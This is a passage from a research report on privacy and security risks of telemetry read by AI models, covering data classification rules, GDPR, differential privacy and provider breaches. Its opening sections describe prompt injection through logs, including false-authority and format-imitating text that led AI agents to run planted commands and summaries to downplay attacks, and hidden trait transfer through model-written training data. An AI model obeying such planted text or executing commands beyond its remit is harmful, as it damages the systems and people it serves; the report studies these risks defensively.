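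In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, direct orders to ignore earlier instructions mostly failed. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's own formatting worked much better. Summaries were the easiest to manipulate. The model usually omitted or played down evidence of an attack and seldom explicitly called it harmless, so a check for wrong labels would miss the problem. The tests covered only one small, older model and used synthetic logs. Much of the research on log summaries that Ma and colleagues reviewed is very recent, so the use of models to summarize logs is growing.

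Hidden messages can do more harm when the model reading them can also act. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. Shah planted commands in 32 logs and other records, disguising most of the commands as repair instructions, and ran each case five times. The test system intercepted every command before it could do harm. Another ten records contained no planted command, though some described repairs that were already finished.

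| Model | Ran the planted command, free to fix faults | Ran it when told only to report | Ran a dangerous command from a harmless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
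| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is for models that were free to fix faults. Some models treat any repair mentioned in a log as something to carry out, so an agent with too much power can do damage without an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran some other dangerous command in 19% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text still influenced it. Commands counted as dangerous if they matched a list of patterns, a method Shah describes as brittle.

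The most effective defence Shah measured was telling the agent to report problems without fixing them, though the company then loses automatic repairs. Of the 32 planted commands, Microsoft's filter for incoming text and an open-source filter each caught 1, and Google's caught none. All three detected the same commands outside a log, so the log format had disguised them. Shah also recommends giving agents only the tools they need and having a person approve every change.

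A filter based on the structure of telemetry may work better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a study in which planted telemetry led operations agents to compromise their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal work.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also pick up a preference from records during training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes comes to favour cats, although the data contains no reference to them.

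Researchers disagree about when this happens. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to be developed from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen, in a test with three animals. But according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the teacher and student needn't share their starting weights, training text, size or architecture.

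That paper used models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, which may explain part of the difference. It also found the effect without LoRA, which the first paper's title names as the cause. LoRA trains a small addition to a model instead of the whole model.

The effect can also spread to related traits and through successive students. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher that favoured one colour sometimes came to prefer a related colour. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

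Most telemetry, such as processor loads and error counts, can't pass on traits in this way because it doesn't come from a language model. The risk arises when a company trains a model on records that another model wrote, such as an agent's action history or its summaries of logs, especially if both share the same base model. No published test of subliminal learning seems to have used such records.

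Searching the records for suspicious content wouldn't help, because they may not contain any. A company can track which model wrote each record and exclude those written by models closely related to the one it is training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on a few tokens where teacher models with different traits would have produced different output, and that masking these tokens mostly prevents it. A company would need some idea of which traits to compare to find these tokens. The paper also presents a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes in the student model's weights, without the training data, so a company could check a model after training it.

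## How do current classification rules treat data that is sensitive only in combination?

Organisations use data classification to decide who may read their data, where it may go and how long to keep it. Most schemes rate one file or one kind of record at a time. A log without names and a list of door-badge entries can therefore each count as harmless, even if someone who has both can tell which employee booked a medical appointment. Some US government rules and much of EU privacy law take combinations into account. They differ on whose ability to combine the data matters and whether anyone has to reassess the data when readers get better at drawing inferences from it.

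### How a classification scheme works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two recent drafts on classification. The earlier one, *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), divides the work among three groups. A dataset's business owner knows its origin and purpose, and has the main role in choosing its classification. Compliance staff know which laws apply to the data. Technology owners enforce the rules and run the systems that hold the data.

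Each classification refers to a set of rules for handling the data, which are kept separately. For example, the rules for one classification might require staff to encrypt the data, limit access to one group and keep the data for at least two years. A label attached to the data records its classification so that software can apply the rules. Labels often get lost when data moves between organisations, which Newhouse and colleagues count among the biggest difficulties.

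The clinic's scheme might look like this.

| Data | Owner | Level | Handling rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' records | Senior doctor | Restricted | Treating staff only, encrypted |
| Invoices | Finance manager | Confidential | Finance staff and auditors |
| Logs, metrics and traces | Head of IT | Internal | All engineers and the outside monitoring company |
| Opening hours | Receptionist | Public | Anyone |

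Telemetry usually falls near the third row, closed to the public but open to every engineer and some suppliers. Part of the reason is that its owner, the head of IT, knows engineers need traces to repair the booking system but may not know that the durations in them reflect the length of patients' medical histories.

### What the NIST drafts cover

Newhouse and colleagues mention aggregation only briefly in the 2023 draft. They note that combining datasets creates a new one, whose labels may need updating, but they give no method for deciding whether the new dataset is more sensitive than its parts.

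Newhouse and colleagues also expect classifications to "tend to be static" while the protection rules change. Their example is health information, whose legal definition stays the same as technology develops. A static classification works for a diagnosis in a patient's file, which is health information whoever reads it, but less well for the duration of a database query, which reveals something about a patient's health only to a reader who can make the connection. They advise organisations to monitor data for changes after labelling it. An old log doesn't change, so this monitoring wouldn't prompt a review when a reader appears who can infer more from it.

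One recommendation for classifying documents automatically is to use the file name, author, creation date and storage location as clues to what a document contains. If the owner's software can infer the contents from these clues, an outsider who has the metadata but not the document may be able to do so too, so metadata is not necessarily harmless.

The newer draft, *Data Classification Practices* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2026), tests commercial classification tools. It uses 25,884 files, including documents, spreadsheets, images and sound recordings, made from a public collection of data on fictitious patients in Massachusetts. Each file could contain up to 12 listed kinds of detail, such as a name, a birthdate, a ZIP code or a billing number. Four tools searched the files for these details and labelled each file according to what they found. A fifth tool let people choose a label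 for each e-mail they sent.

One tool labelled 12,431 files as highly private and 10,363 as containing highly sensitive health information. Newhouse and colleagues don't report how many labels were correct, so the test shows that the tools run but not how accurate they are.

The test did not require the tools to infer anything or compare files. A search for the 12 kinds of detail would miss a log line such as `12:40:07 GET /book/dermatology`, which contains none of them. If one file listed birthdates, ZIP codes and diagnoses, and another listed birthdates, ZIP codes and names, the tools would label each file by its own contents, although the two files together could connect names to diagnoses. One tool, made by Trellix, did raise a file's level when it found more instances of a detail, so a file with hundreds of birthdates could rank above a letter with one. This is a simple form of aggregation,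 limited to a single file.

The draft also includes an example policy that rates a customer's name and birthdate "Privacy High" and the number of support tickets they have opened "Privacy Medium". The ticket count, which Newhouse and colleagues describe as customer metadata, is the item in the draft closest to telemetry, and the draft gives it the lower rating without analyzing what it might reveal.

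The deadline for comments was 30 March 2026. In April, NIST's page for the draft by Newhouse and colleagues listed no final version.

### Aggregation in older federal guidance

FIPS 199, a NIST standard from 2004, requires US federal agencies to rate each type of information low, moderate or high, according to the harm that would follow if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A system then takes the highest rating of any information it holds, a method known as the high-water mark. This method can't detect a harmful combination by itself, because a system that holds only low-rated information is still rated low.

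A companion guide, NIST's SP 800-60, corrects for this. In its 2008 edition, Stine, Kissel and colleagues warn that a large amount of one type of information can reveal sensitive patterns or plans, and that several innocuous types can do the same together. If a review finds such an effect, the agency may need to raise the system's rating. They also observed that tools for aggregation and inference were improving rapidly. But the guide relies on the reviewer's judgement, and a reviewer who doesn't think of a possible inference has no reason to raise the rating.

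### The US rule on compilations

The most explicit US rule on combined data applies to state secrets. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify information if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. The level is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standard for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government.

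The clause covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to most companies' telemetry. It does show how hard such a rule is to write. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. It isn't clear how to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499.

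### The case against classifying compilations

Quist, a classification officer at the US nuclear site Oak Ridge, argued that officials should never classify a compilation of unclassified items unless the compiler has added expert knowledge. An adversary who can obtain each item can also assemble them, so classifying the compilation adds cost and protects nothing. A Pentagon committee had similarly called the practice an attempt "to do the impossible" in 1956.

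Quist wrote that if a combination of facts is secret, officials should classify at least one fact that an adversary would need to complete it. He called this the keystone principle.

In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission applied the same idea to records that resemble telemetry. A single production or shipping record showed only a small quantity of material, but enough of them together revealed an important total. The commission therefore gave enough of the individual records a higher classification that nobody could work out the total from the rest. In 1950 it had instead told a contractor to give a whole store of documents stronger protection if their combined contents allowed someone to estimate a Top Secret figure. Quist considered the 1950 instruction improper.

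Quist also argued that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage by definition, releasing any number of them does none either, since the sum of zeros is zero. This assumes that damages add up, but a log and a colleague's memory can together identify a patient when neither could alone. Quist accepted that officials may classify information because of its association with other information. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which records to restrict, not whether combinations can be dangerous.

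The keystone principle is harder to apply to telemetry, because one clue can often replace another. If a company hides which subnet an employee uses, a reader may use login times or a device number instead. Quist's main objection is also weaker inside an organisation because, although an adversary can collect public documents independently, an outsider can't normally collect the clinic's logs, staff rota and badge entries. Restricting access to the central store where these records are combined therefore gives some protection, as the commission assumed in its 1950 instruction.

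Another part of Quist's approach has aged better. He insisted that classifiers assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified information. He also considered an exception for compilations that would take an adversary a lot of work. Officials already classified some scientific data for that reason, and a Manhattan Project guideline had set the threshold at 15 person-years. Quist rejected the exception for compilations that require only labour and no expertise. Under his rule, an organisation can't call a combination safe merely because assembling it would be tedious, so the rule wouldn't become outdated when software made the work easy.

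Quist was less successful with thresholds. He thought it sound in theory to treat a compilation of 100 Confidential items as Secret. But someone cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then know Secret information without breaking any rule. An organisation that limited how many logs its staff could combine would have the same problem, and an AI agent with access to all the logs could reach the limit in a single task.

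### The mosaic theory in court

Under the mosaic theory in US law, pieces of information that are harmless individually can be revealing when combined. Agencies use the theory to refuse requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence gathering to building a mosaic from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces.

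Quist describes several cases in which judges had to decide when unclassified information can be classified in combination. In one, a newspaper reporter asked the Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release the full set, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1982, relying mainly on statements from three generals that the Army had always considered the information classified.

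In a 1987 case about a bulletin of military research reports, another appeals court accepted the theory but sent the case back for more evidence. Among other things, it wanted to know whether a significant number of the entries had also appeared in a catalogue available at public libraries. This mattered because a compilation reveals little to a reader who can already get the same entries elsewhere.

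In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2005), David Pozen accepts that the mosaic theory is basically valid but objects that agencies apply it in ways nobody can disprove. An outsider can't show that no adversary has the missing pieces. Since almost any record could complete some unknown picture, an agency can use the theory to justify withholding almost anything. Pozen therefore argues that courts should examine such claims more closely instead of deferring to the agency.

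Too much secrecy also causes practical problems. The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the president and Congress on declassification. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists overclassification among the board's main concerns, partly because it slows intelligence sharing. ISOO reports that more than 1,200 appeals are waiting for a final decision, more than half of them because an agency missed its deadline. These figures cover classification in general, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from compilations. But a company that restricted all its telemetry because it might be sensitive in combination would slow down its own engineers too.

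### Whether a person is identifiable under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data rather than ranking data by level. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a record without names can qualify if someone can connect it to a person by combining it with other information.

The GDPR treats a record as personal data if a person can be identified from it by means "reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation holding the data or by someone else. Its introductory text lists factors to consider, including the cost of identification, the time it takes, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. A drop in the cost of re-identification to a few dollars per person is therefore directly relevant to whether a record is personal data.

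The EU's Court of Justice applied the same approach to server logs in *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), under the law that preceded the GDPR. German government websites recorded each visitor's IP address, the page requested, the time and the amount of data transferred. The government couldn't identify visitors from these addresses, but their internet providers could. The court ruled that the addresses were personal data for the government if it had legal means to identify visitors with the providers' help. They would not be personal data if the law prohibited identification, or if it took so much time, money and labour that the risk of it was insignificant.

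In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025), the court considered data that one organisation could link to individuals and another perhaps could not. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names.

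The court ruled, under a parallel law for EU institutions, that coded data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. It may not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, including by checking it against other sources. The data remained personal for the SRB, which had to tell people, when collecting their comments, who might receive them.

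The same reasoning would apply if the clinic replaced user numbers with codes and sent its logs to a monitoring company. The logs would still be personal data for the clinic. Whether they were personal data for the monitoring company would depend on what else it knew and what tools it had, so the answer could change if the company began using an agent that searches public registers.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information wouldn't be personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Commission could also set criteria for when coded data stops being personal for certain organisations. The changes will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on them.

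### Sensitive facts that the data doesn't state

The GDPR bars organisations from processing data that reveals certain facts about a person, including their health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. The question is whether this rule also covers records that imply such a fact without stating it.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OT* (C-184/20, 2022) that publishing personal data counts as processing sensitive data if the data can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official website published details from the declarations, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation through comparison or deduction.

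Later judgments apply the rule to records that are more like telemetry. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the court ruled that records of visits to websites can be sensitive data if they reveal a protected fact. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it ruled that a customer's order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even if it is only probable that the medicines are for that customer. A log entry that links an identifiable patient to `/book/dermatology` would probably be health data too.

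The judgments don't set a minimum probability for an inference. This matters for weak signals. For example, a classifier can use GPU activity to flag cancer-related prompts, but only about half of its flags are correct. If any improvement on the base rate counts, nearly every detailed record about an identifiable person could become sensitive data as readers get better at drawing inferences. Pozen's criticism of the mosaic theory would then apply too, because a rule that covers almost everything doesn't help an organisation decide what to protect first.

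### Whether better readers lead to a review

The table compares the rules on two points. Quist's rule is a proposal, and the others are official guidance or law.

| Rule | Does the result depend on the reader? | Does a better reader require a new review? |
|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues, 2023 draft | No, the owner goes by the data's type, source and content | No, monitoring looks for changes in the data |
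| Newhouse and colleagues, 2026 draft | No, the tools look for listed details | No |
| FIPS 199 and SP 800-60 | Indirectly, through the estimate of harm | Not explicitly, though the guide warns that inference tools are improving |
| Executive Order 13526 | Indirectly, through the estimate of damage | Partly, through periodic reviews |
| Quist's proposed rule | No, the classifier always assumes an expert | Not explicitly |
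| GDPR, whether a person is identifiable | Yes, including what the reader can obtain from others | In effect, because the test includes current technology |
| GDPR, whether data is sensitive | Partly, through what a reader can deduce | In effect, if new deductions become possible |

The Obama administration's order requires each agency head to review the agency's classification guidance periodically so that it reflects current circumstances. The review must use an up-to-date assessment of the likely damage from disclosure, which could prompt an agency to consider what new AI models can infer. But the order directs reviewers to look for classified information that no longer needs protection, not for unclassified records that have become more revealing.

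The newer procedures, which ISOO (2026) issued in August for the panel that hears declassification appeals, have the same emphasis. Staff will check that agencies have updated their guidance to reflect the panel's decisions, which helps release information that no longer needs to be secret. The procedures don't create a similar check on records that look harmless.

The GDPR has a stronger effect on old logs because it counts storage as processing. As long as a company keeps a log, it must therefore judge whether people can be identified from it with current technology. If the company has formally assessed the privacy risks, it must also review that assessment when the risks change. The GDPR doesn't set a schedule for either or prescribe a test of what a reader can infer, so the company has to notice for itself when readers become able to infer more.

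## How should classification change when the reader is a capable model?

A classification scheme could rate data on what a capable reader can infer from it, as well as on what it contains. This would make the reassessment that the GDPR implicitly requires a routine check. The evidence on logs, traffic and hardware readings suggests six changes.

| Change | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Label data by what a test reader can infer from it | A search for listed details misses facts that the data only implies |
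| Label collections as well as records | Harmless records can identify someone together |
| Make access depend on the reader's tools and other data | A log reveals more to a colleague with the staff rota than to a stranger |
| Limit how much one reader may combine | A person or agent with access to everything can make every link |
| Keep detailed records for less time | Future tools can analyse today's logs |
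| Repeat the test when models improve | A label can go out of date while the data stays the same |

Nobody seems to have published a scheme that applies all six to telemetry. Proposals and calculations here without a named source are original analysis, not established practice.

### Labels based on what a reader can infer

The closest published proposal, *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026), describes a gateway for text that staff send to outside AI models. The gateway applies a test that the UK's data protection regulator uses to judge whether a competent person with the internet, public records and AI tools could identify someone from the text. A language model works through written rules based on the GDPR and estimates how many real people or organisations fit the description. If the estimate is below five, the model makes the details more general, for example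 by replacing "Project Titan" with "a strategic internal initiative".

The gateway neutralised 90% of the risks to trade secrets, while pattern matching neutralised less than 5%. But the figure of five is the model's own estimate, and nobody has a list of everyone in the world to check it against. Grötzner and Tippe also used a large model in place of one that a company could run itself, and found that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters weren't yet good enough.

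A similar test for telemetry could have five steps:

1. The data's owner lists the private questions that matter, such as which employees often ask about an illness.
2. A tester gives the data to several readers, along with everything else that its intended users can open.
3. The tester removes the target's own records and asks again, to find out what a guess would score.
4. The owner sets the level by the most sensitive question that the readers answer clearly better with the records than without them. A few people whom the readers identify confidently count, even if the average score barely changes.
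5. The owner records the date, the readers, their tools and the other data on the label.

The readers used in the test should include a classifier trained on labelled examples. Most of the known attacks on traffic, GPU readings and routing logs used small specialised programs rather than language models. A language model that only read a routing log would probably miss the signal, so the log would wrongly pass the test.

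The tester can check the readers by planting known facts in a copy of the data, as Al Ameen did. Each of the four language models in that experiment missed more than a quarter of the planted facts, so one model's failure to find something is weak evidence that the data is safe.

### One gateway log under two schemes

Suppose a company of 1,000 employees sends its AI requests through a gateway, and a router picks a cheap or a strong model for each one. Every request leaves a line like this:

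`2026-12-01 12:40:07, key-0417, small-model, 412 tokens, $0.0002`

Under a content-based scheme, the owner looks for names, birthdates, diagnoses and message text. The line contains none of these, so the owner rates the log Internal. All engineers, the finance department and an outside monitoring company may read it, and nobody sets a date for deleting it.

Real gateway records often have a similar audience. In Chen's survey of eleven systems, finance staff could see totals by model and by hour or day, and on some platforms by user. Security teams receive the individual lines once a company exports them to its security monitoring system. Even in privacy modes that remove the text, outside monitoring companies still receive the model, token count, cost and a user or session identifier. Amazon's cloud records who called which model and keeps those records for 90 days by default.

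Under an inference-based scheme, the owner asks whether a reader could tell who often asks about health. The owner can use Chen's results instead of running a test. Twenty routing decisions per person identified those who often asked medical questions with an AUC of 0.71, or up to 0.92 if the router sorted requests by subject. Anyone with the list that matches keys to employees can then name these people.

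The owner would therefore give the log two levels. A single line without its key could stay Internal. The full log, which anyone can sort by key, should be Restricted if the company uses a subject-based router. With the weaker signal, a reader would mostly pick out the wrong people, but the log would still need more protection than Internal because a manager could act on a wrong guess.

The company can keep most of the log's usefulness by changing the fields.

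| Field | What it gives a reader | Change | What engineers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A match with a calendar, door-badge entry or traffic record | Keep exact times for two weeks, then round to the hour | The order of events in faults that they find late |
| User key | One person's whole history | Separate: use a new random code each day and lock away the list that links codes to keys | The ability to follow one user's recurring problem without approval |
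| Model | A clue to the subject | Keep it in the engineers' copy, drop it from the finance copy | Little, since they can still compare the models' faults |
| Token count | A clue to the subject, and sometimes to the exact conversation | Round it after two weeks | Small changes in the length of requests |
| Cost | The model, when divided by the token count | Drop it from each line and keep monthly totals by department | A quick way to trace a surprising bill to one user |

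The cost must be removed because it could reveal the model even when the name is gone. In the benchmark that Chen used, 1,000 prompts cost $3.29 with GPT-4 and $0.13 with Mixtral, a 25-fold difference. A reader with the token count and the cost could easily tell which model had answered.

Exact token counts can also identify a conversation. Chen replaced users' scrambled addresses with random numbers but still decided not to publish the per-request tables, because token counts and router scores could link a row to its original conversation. Rounding the counts makes that linking harder but does less to hide what the conversation is about. Chen's length-only classifier picked out harassment and sexual requests fairly well with only 20 length bands. It is therefore more important to separate counts from users' identities than to round them.

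Finance should receive totals by department, not by employee, since a per-person bill reveals almost as much as the full log. A department of two would need to share a total with another department.

Even then, someone with both the engineers' copy and the company's traffic records could often work out who sent a request. The engineers' copy has exact times and token counts, and the traffic records have exact times, byte counts and employees' network addresses. The company would therefore have to test the two together.

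### Deciding who may combine what

Testing every possible collection isn't practical. A company with 400 sources of telemetry has 79,800 pairs of sources and more than 10 million groups of three. Most of these don't matter, because nobody can open exactly those sources. The company could instead run one test for each role, covering everything that role can open. With 30 roles, that means 30 tests, plus a new one when someone changes jobs and keeps their old access.

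Each test should also cover the role's tools. The agents that identified phone owners from location records relied on a public register and web searches, so an agent with the same records but no web access would have found it harder. A simple rule would be to give an agent the web or the coded log, but not both in the same task. An engineer would then have to look up unfamiliar error messages online for the agent reading the log. Telling an agent not to link records is a weaker safeguard, as the InferLink test showed.

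Limits on how much one reader may combine are as easy to get around as Quist's thresholds. Like limits on hidden messages, they can also still let a short secret through. It would be safer to combine the data inside one service that returns only totals, but a minimum group size isn't enough to protect those totals. Suppose the minimum is ten people. A manager asks how many requests a department of 20 sent to a health assistant, then asks about the 19 people other than Ana. The service answers both questions, and subtracting the second answer from the first gives Ana's total.

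### Differential privacy and RAPPOR

Differential privacy protects Ana by adding random noise to every answer. A reporting method M has ε-differential privacy if the following holds for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε at 0.1, no result is more than about 1.11 times as likely with Ana's data as without it. With ε at 3, the limit is about 20 times, which is weak protection. The limit applies to every reader, however capable and well informed, because no computation on the noisy answer can remove it. Unlike the other protections, it doesn't need to be retested when models improve. A reader can still learn facts about groups and use them to guess about individuals.

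For telemetry, "one person's data" has to mean all of that person's records. If the noise only limits the privacy loss to ε for each log line, the loss for someone with 1,000 lines could be as high as 1,000ε.

An early use of the idea in telemetry was RAPPOR, which Google researchers published in 2014 and used to collect statistics from the Chrome browser. RAPPOR adds the noise on the user's device, so the company receives only the noisy answer. In a simplified version, a program that has to report whether its user did something flips a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it flips again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. The program therefore reports "yes" 75% of the time when the true answer is "yes" and 25% of the time when it is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

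Nobody can be sure about any one user, but the total is still useful if there are enough people. If 50 of 1,000 employees have used a health assistant, about 275 programs will report "yes". Subtracting the 250 expected from chance and doubling the result gives 50, with a typical error of about 27, so the estimate is nearly useless. For a million users with the same rate of use, the estimate would be 50,000 with a typical error of about 870. A browser maker has enough users for this method, but most companies are too small. Smaller companies could instead add noise to the total, which gives an error of about one person at the same ε, but then they have to trust whoever holds the true answers.

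Repeated reports can also reveal the true answer. If the true answer were "yes", a program that flipped new coins every day would report "yes" on about three days in four, and a reader would soon notice. RAPPOR therefore randomises each answer once, saves the result and reuses it. It then adds fresh noise to each report so that the saved answer doesn't become a label someone could use to track the browser.

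Chen tested the coin method on routing itself, replacing half of the router's decisions with coin flips. On RouterBench, RouteLLM's largest gap for a sensitive subject fell from 42 to 22 points. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.0%, because RouteLLM had been choosing worse than chance. With the other router, notdiamond-0001, the gap also halved and accuracy fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. But every request uses new coins, so the privacy losses add up, and after 20 requests ε could reach 22, which provides practically no privacy guarantee.

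Differential privacy works for dashboards and bills, such as the gateway's monthly totals, but not for an engineer who needs to know exactly what happened to one failed request. Grötzner and Tippe point out a similar problem with adding noise to the words of a prompt, since a changed variable name can stop a program from working.

### Deleting details or making them coarser

For records that people have to read individually, the main choices are redaction, which removes a detail, and coarsening, which replaces it with something true but less exact. Al Ameen compared them on 188 of the facts planted in the public records of invented firms. One article stated that the board of directors had the final say over major investments. The coarser version mentioned only "senior governance". Coarsening replaced other facts with a wider range of numbers or a longer period.

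Coarsening and deletion both hid every fact from all four language models, including the facts each model had found before. Coarsening changed 40% fewer characters than deletion and disturbed 3 answers to other questions, compared with 8 for deletion. Adding neutral sentences while leaving the facts in place didn't work. The models missed some facts they had found before but found others they had missed, so the changes were probably due to chance.

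Another advantage of coarsening is that it leaves no gap. A reader can infer from a missing figure that something has happened. Al Ameen describes investors who had estimated a retailer's sales from its order numbers. When the retailer began to skip numbers, the investors detected that too from their timed counts.

Al Ameen acknowledges that the experiment was an easy case. Each fact appeared in only one place, so a change there was almost certain to hide it. Even so, one unchanged sentence let the models work out roughly what a firm had hidden about its hiring.

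Telemetry often supports the same inference in several ways. Suppose a reader could identify the clinic's dermatology patient from the page address and the time of day, from the page address and the browser version, or from the response time and the time of day. To hide the patient, the clinic has to break all three combinations. It could do this by blurring the page address and the time of day, the page address and the response time, or the time of day and the browser version. Every option blurs either the time of day or the response time, the data engineers need most.

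Al Ameen mentions a military example of the same approach. Routine flight filings had let an enemy anticipate a third of bombing missions. After an audit of what the filings revealed, the military changed them, and the share fell to one in twenty. The comparison with telemetry is close because the filings were routine records that people needed for their work, and they stayed in use after the changes.

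### Sending logs to a hosted model

When a company uses an AI provider to analyse its logs, or to test how sensitive they are, it sends the logs to the provider as a prompt. Many providers offer a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. A recent experiment shows how much a company using this setting must still trust the provider.

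*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports what happened when researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and canaries, which are working passwords or keys that give access to nothing valuable and alert their owner when used. Some were keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so its use showed which prompt someone had read.

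The canaries revealed breaches at three companies that host AI models. According to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026), the earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about its breach until Dragos told them. In the largest, intruders took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

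*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen from the other two hosts had carried the no-retention setting. The setting limits what a provider keeps, but an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is processing it. The same article describes sellers in an AI marketplace who could read customers' prompts just by turning on request logging.

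Some leaks involved no intruder. Systems at one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts its models received, and in about two-thirds of the requests Dragos marked as no-retention or no-data-collection. Large US providers also opened some links after a request.

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many such hosts. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the no-retention label from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some only as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

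Two days later the Chinese developer MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had copied links out of some requests, including no-retention requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has since deleted the links and turned off the mechanism where it had confirmed the problem. Some of the content that a privacy setting was meant to keep out of storage had ended up in operational telemetry.

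The study probably undercounts theft, because an intruder who copied a prompt without using its keys or links would not have triggered an alert. It doesn't show how often providers leak, and it tested bait prompts rather than company logs. But logs contain the same kinds of keys and links, so a company should remove these before sending logs to a provider. A court can also override a provider's promise to delete logs. Grötzner and Tippe note that litigation forced OpenAI to suspend its normal deletion of logs.

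Running a model on the company's own machines avoids these risks, but the analysis may be weaker, as it was in Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment on recognising attacks. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

A company could also have a local model or program replace names, addresses and keys with codes before a hosted model analyses the logs. It would have to test the cleaned logs too, because the models that were supposed to remove private details from Clio's summaries often left them in.

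### What security teams need to keep

Stricter labels could stop security teams from seeing an attack, because investigators need the exact commands, accounts and addresses that a privacy filter would remove. Grötzner and Tippe found the same conflict in technical prompts, where they couldn't get both strong privacy and a good answer if the answer depended on a company's own error codes.

Short retention makes this worse. Chen recommends that gateways limit retention time by default, to restrict what a thief or a court could later obtain. But Lupinacci and colleagues cite reports that advanced attackers typically stay hidden for 100 to more than 200 days. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, intruders had been inside victims' networks for about 14 months. The victims' logs contained signs of the attack, but nobody had connected them. A company that deleted its logs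 after two weeks would have lost most of that evidence.

Retention should therefore depend on the field. An investigator may need a year-old record of which program connected to which address, but is unlikely to need the token count of a year-old AI request. The company could keep the detailed security records in an encrypted archive that takes two people to open. This would keep out most staff and their agents, but a thief who obtained both the archive and its keys could still analyze the records with whatever models existed by then.

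Security staff would also need full access during an emergency, without waiting for approval. The company could allow this and review the access afterwards, provided that those staff can't change the record of who opened what.

### Too many warnings, or the wrong test reader

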